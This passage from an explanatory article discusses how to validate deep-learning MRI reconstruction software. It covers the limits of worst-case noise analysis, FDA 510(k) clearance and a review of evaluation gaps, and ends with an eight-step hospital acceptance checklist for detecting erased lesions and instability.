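The bounds can be too pessimistic because they account for the worst possible noise within the noise limit. Two images can share a feasible set if their measurements differ by less than $2\varepsilon$. With 2% noise, this includes images with and without the sharp ten-pixel lesion, even though the lesion would remain easy to detect under random noise of that size.

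The MRI experiments used a single coil. Knoll and colleagues point out that with 15 coils, even an 8× scan records more values than there are unknowns, although many of those values are nearly redundant. Removing every component that alters the measurements could then remove almost all of the detail. A multi-coil version would have to keep components that the scan records too faintly to distinguish from noise.

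### What regulators ask

In the United States, reconstruction software usually reaches the market through the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) 510(k) process. The manufacturer must show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, meaning it has the same intended use and is as safe and effective. This standard sets no maximum rate of erased lesions and does not itself require a search for worst-case noise, but the FDA can request further data for a particular product.

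Clearance therefore does not prove that anyone has run such a search. All the products in Haller and colleagues' review had FDA clearance or the European CE mark, yet fewer than a third of the studies clearly examined small lesions. In summarizing the evidence, Haller and colleagues count tests of visual quality, noise and small lesions, but have no category for worst-case perturbations. They call on researchers and radiology societies to establish assessment criteria.

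They also note that manufacturers reveal little about how their products work, and that a radiologist may not know whether a scanner has applied learned enhancement. A hospital can read the FDA's public summary for a product and ask the manufacturer which scanners and acceleration factors the tests covered, how small the lesions were, how many disappeared, and whether anyone searched for worst-case inputs.

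### An acceptance checklist

The order runs roughly from cheap tests to expensive ones. A failure at one step should be explained before the next begins.

| Step | Failures it can catch | Failures it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the scanner, sampling pattern and smallest important lesion. Compare the lesion's trace with the noise. | A scan too incomplete or too noisy to show the lesion | A network that ignores adequate data |
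| 2. Reconstruct ordinary scans from the hospital's own scanner, including healthy people. | Incompatible data formats, unfamiliar anatomy, common false structures | Rare errors, and erased lesions if everyone is healthy |
| 3. Turn the mismatch with the measurements into an image and inspect it. | Added or erased structures that leave a clear trace | Errors in the null space, and harmful noise already in the data |
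| 4. Insert lesions of decreasing size and contrast at many positions. Record the contrast of each one. | Erasure of small structures, and weak areas in the image | Loss of real lesions that look different from the inserted ones |
| 5. Paste important lesions into reconstructions, or remove them, without changing the measurements. | Lesions that the scan cannot confirm or exclude | Details nobody thought to try |
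| 6. Search for worst-case noise aimed at lesions. Repeat with random noise of the same size, small rotations and changed sampling. | Instability, and dependence on one exact scan setting | Worse perturbations that the search did not find, and lesions lost without any disturbance |
| 7. Have radiologists check at least 299 real lesions from different patients for each important lesion type, then run a blinded reading study. | Miss rates of 1% or more, false alarms, misleading changes in appearance | Rarer losses, and lesion types with few examples |
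| 8. After introduction, regularly acquire a complete scan alongside the fast one, and repeat the tests after every software update. | Changes in patients, scanners or software | Errors in the many scans without a complete one for comparison |
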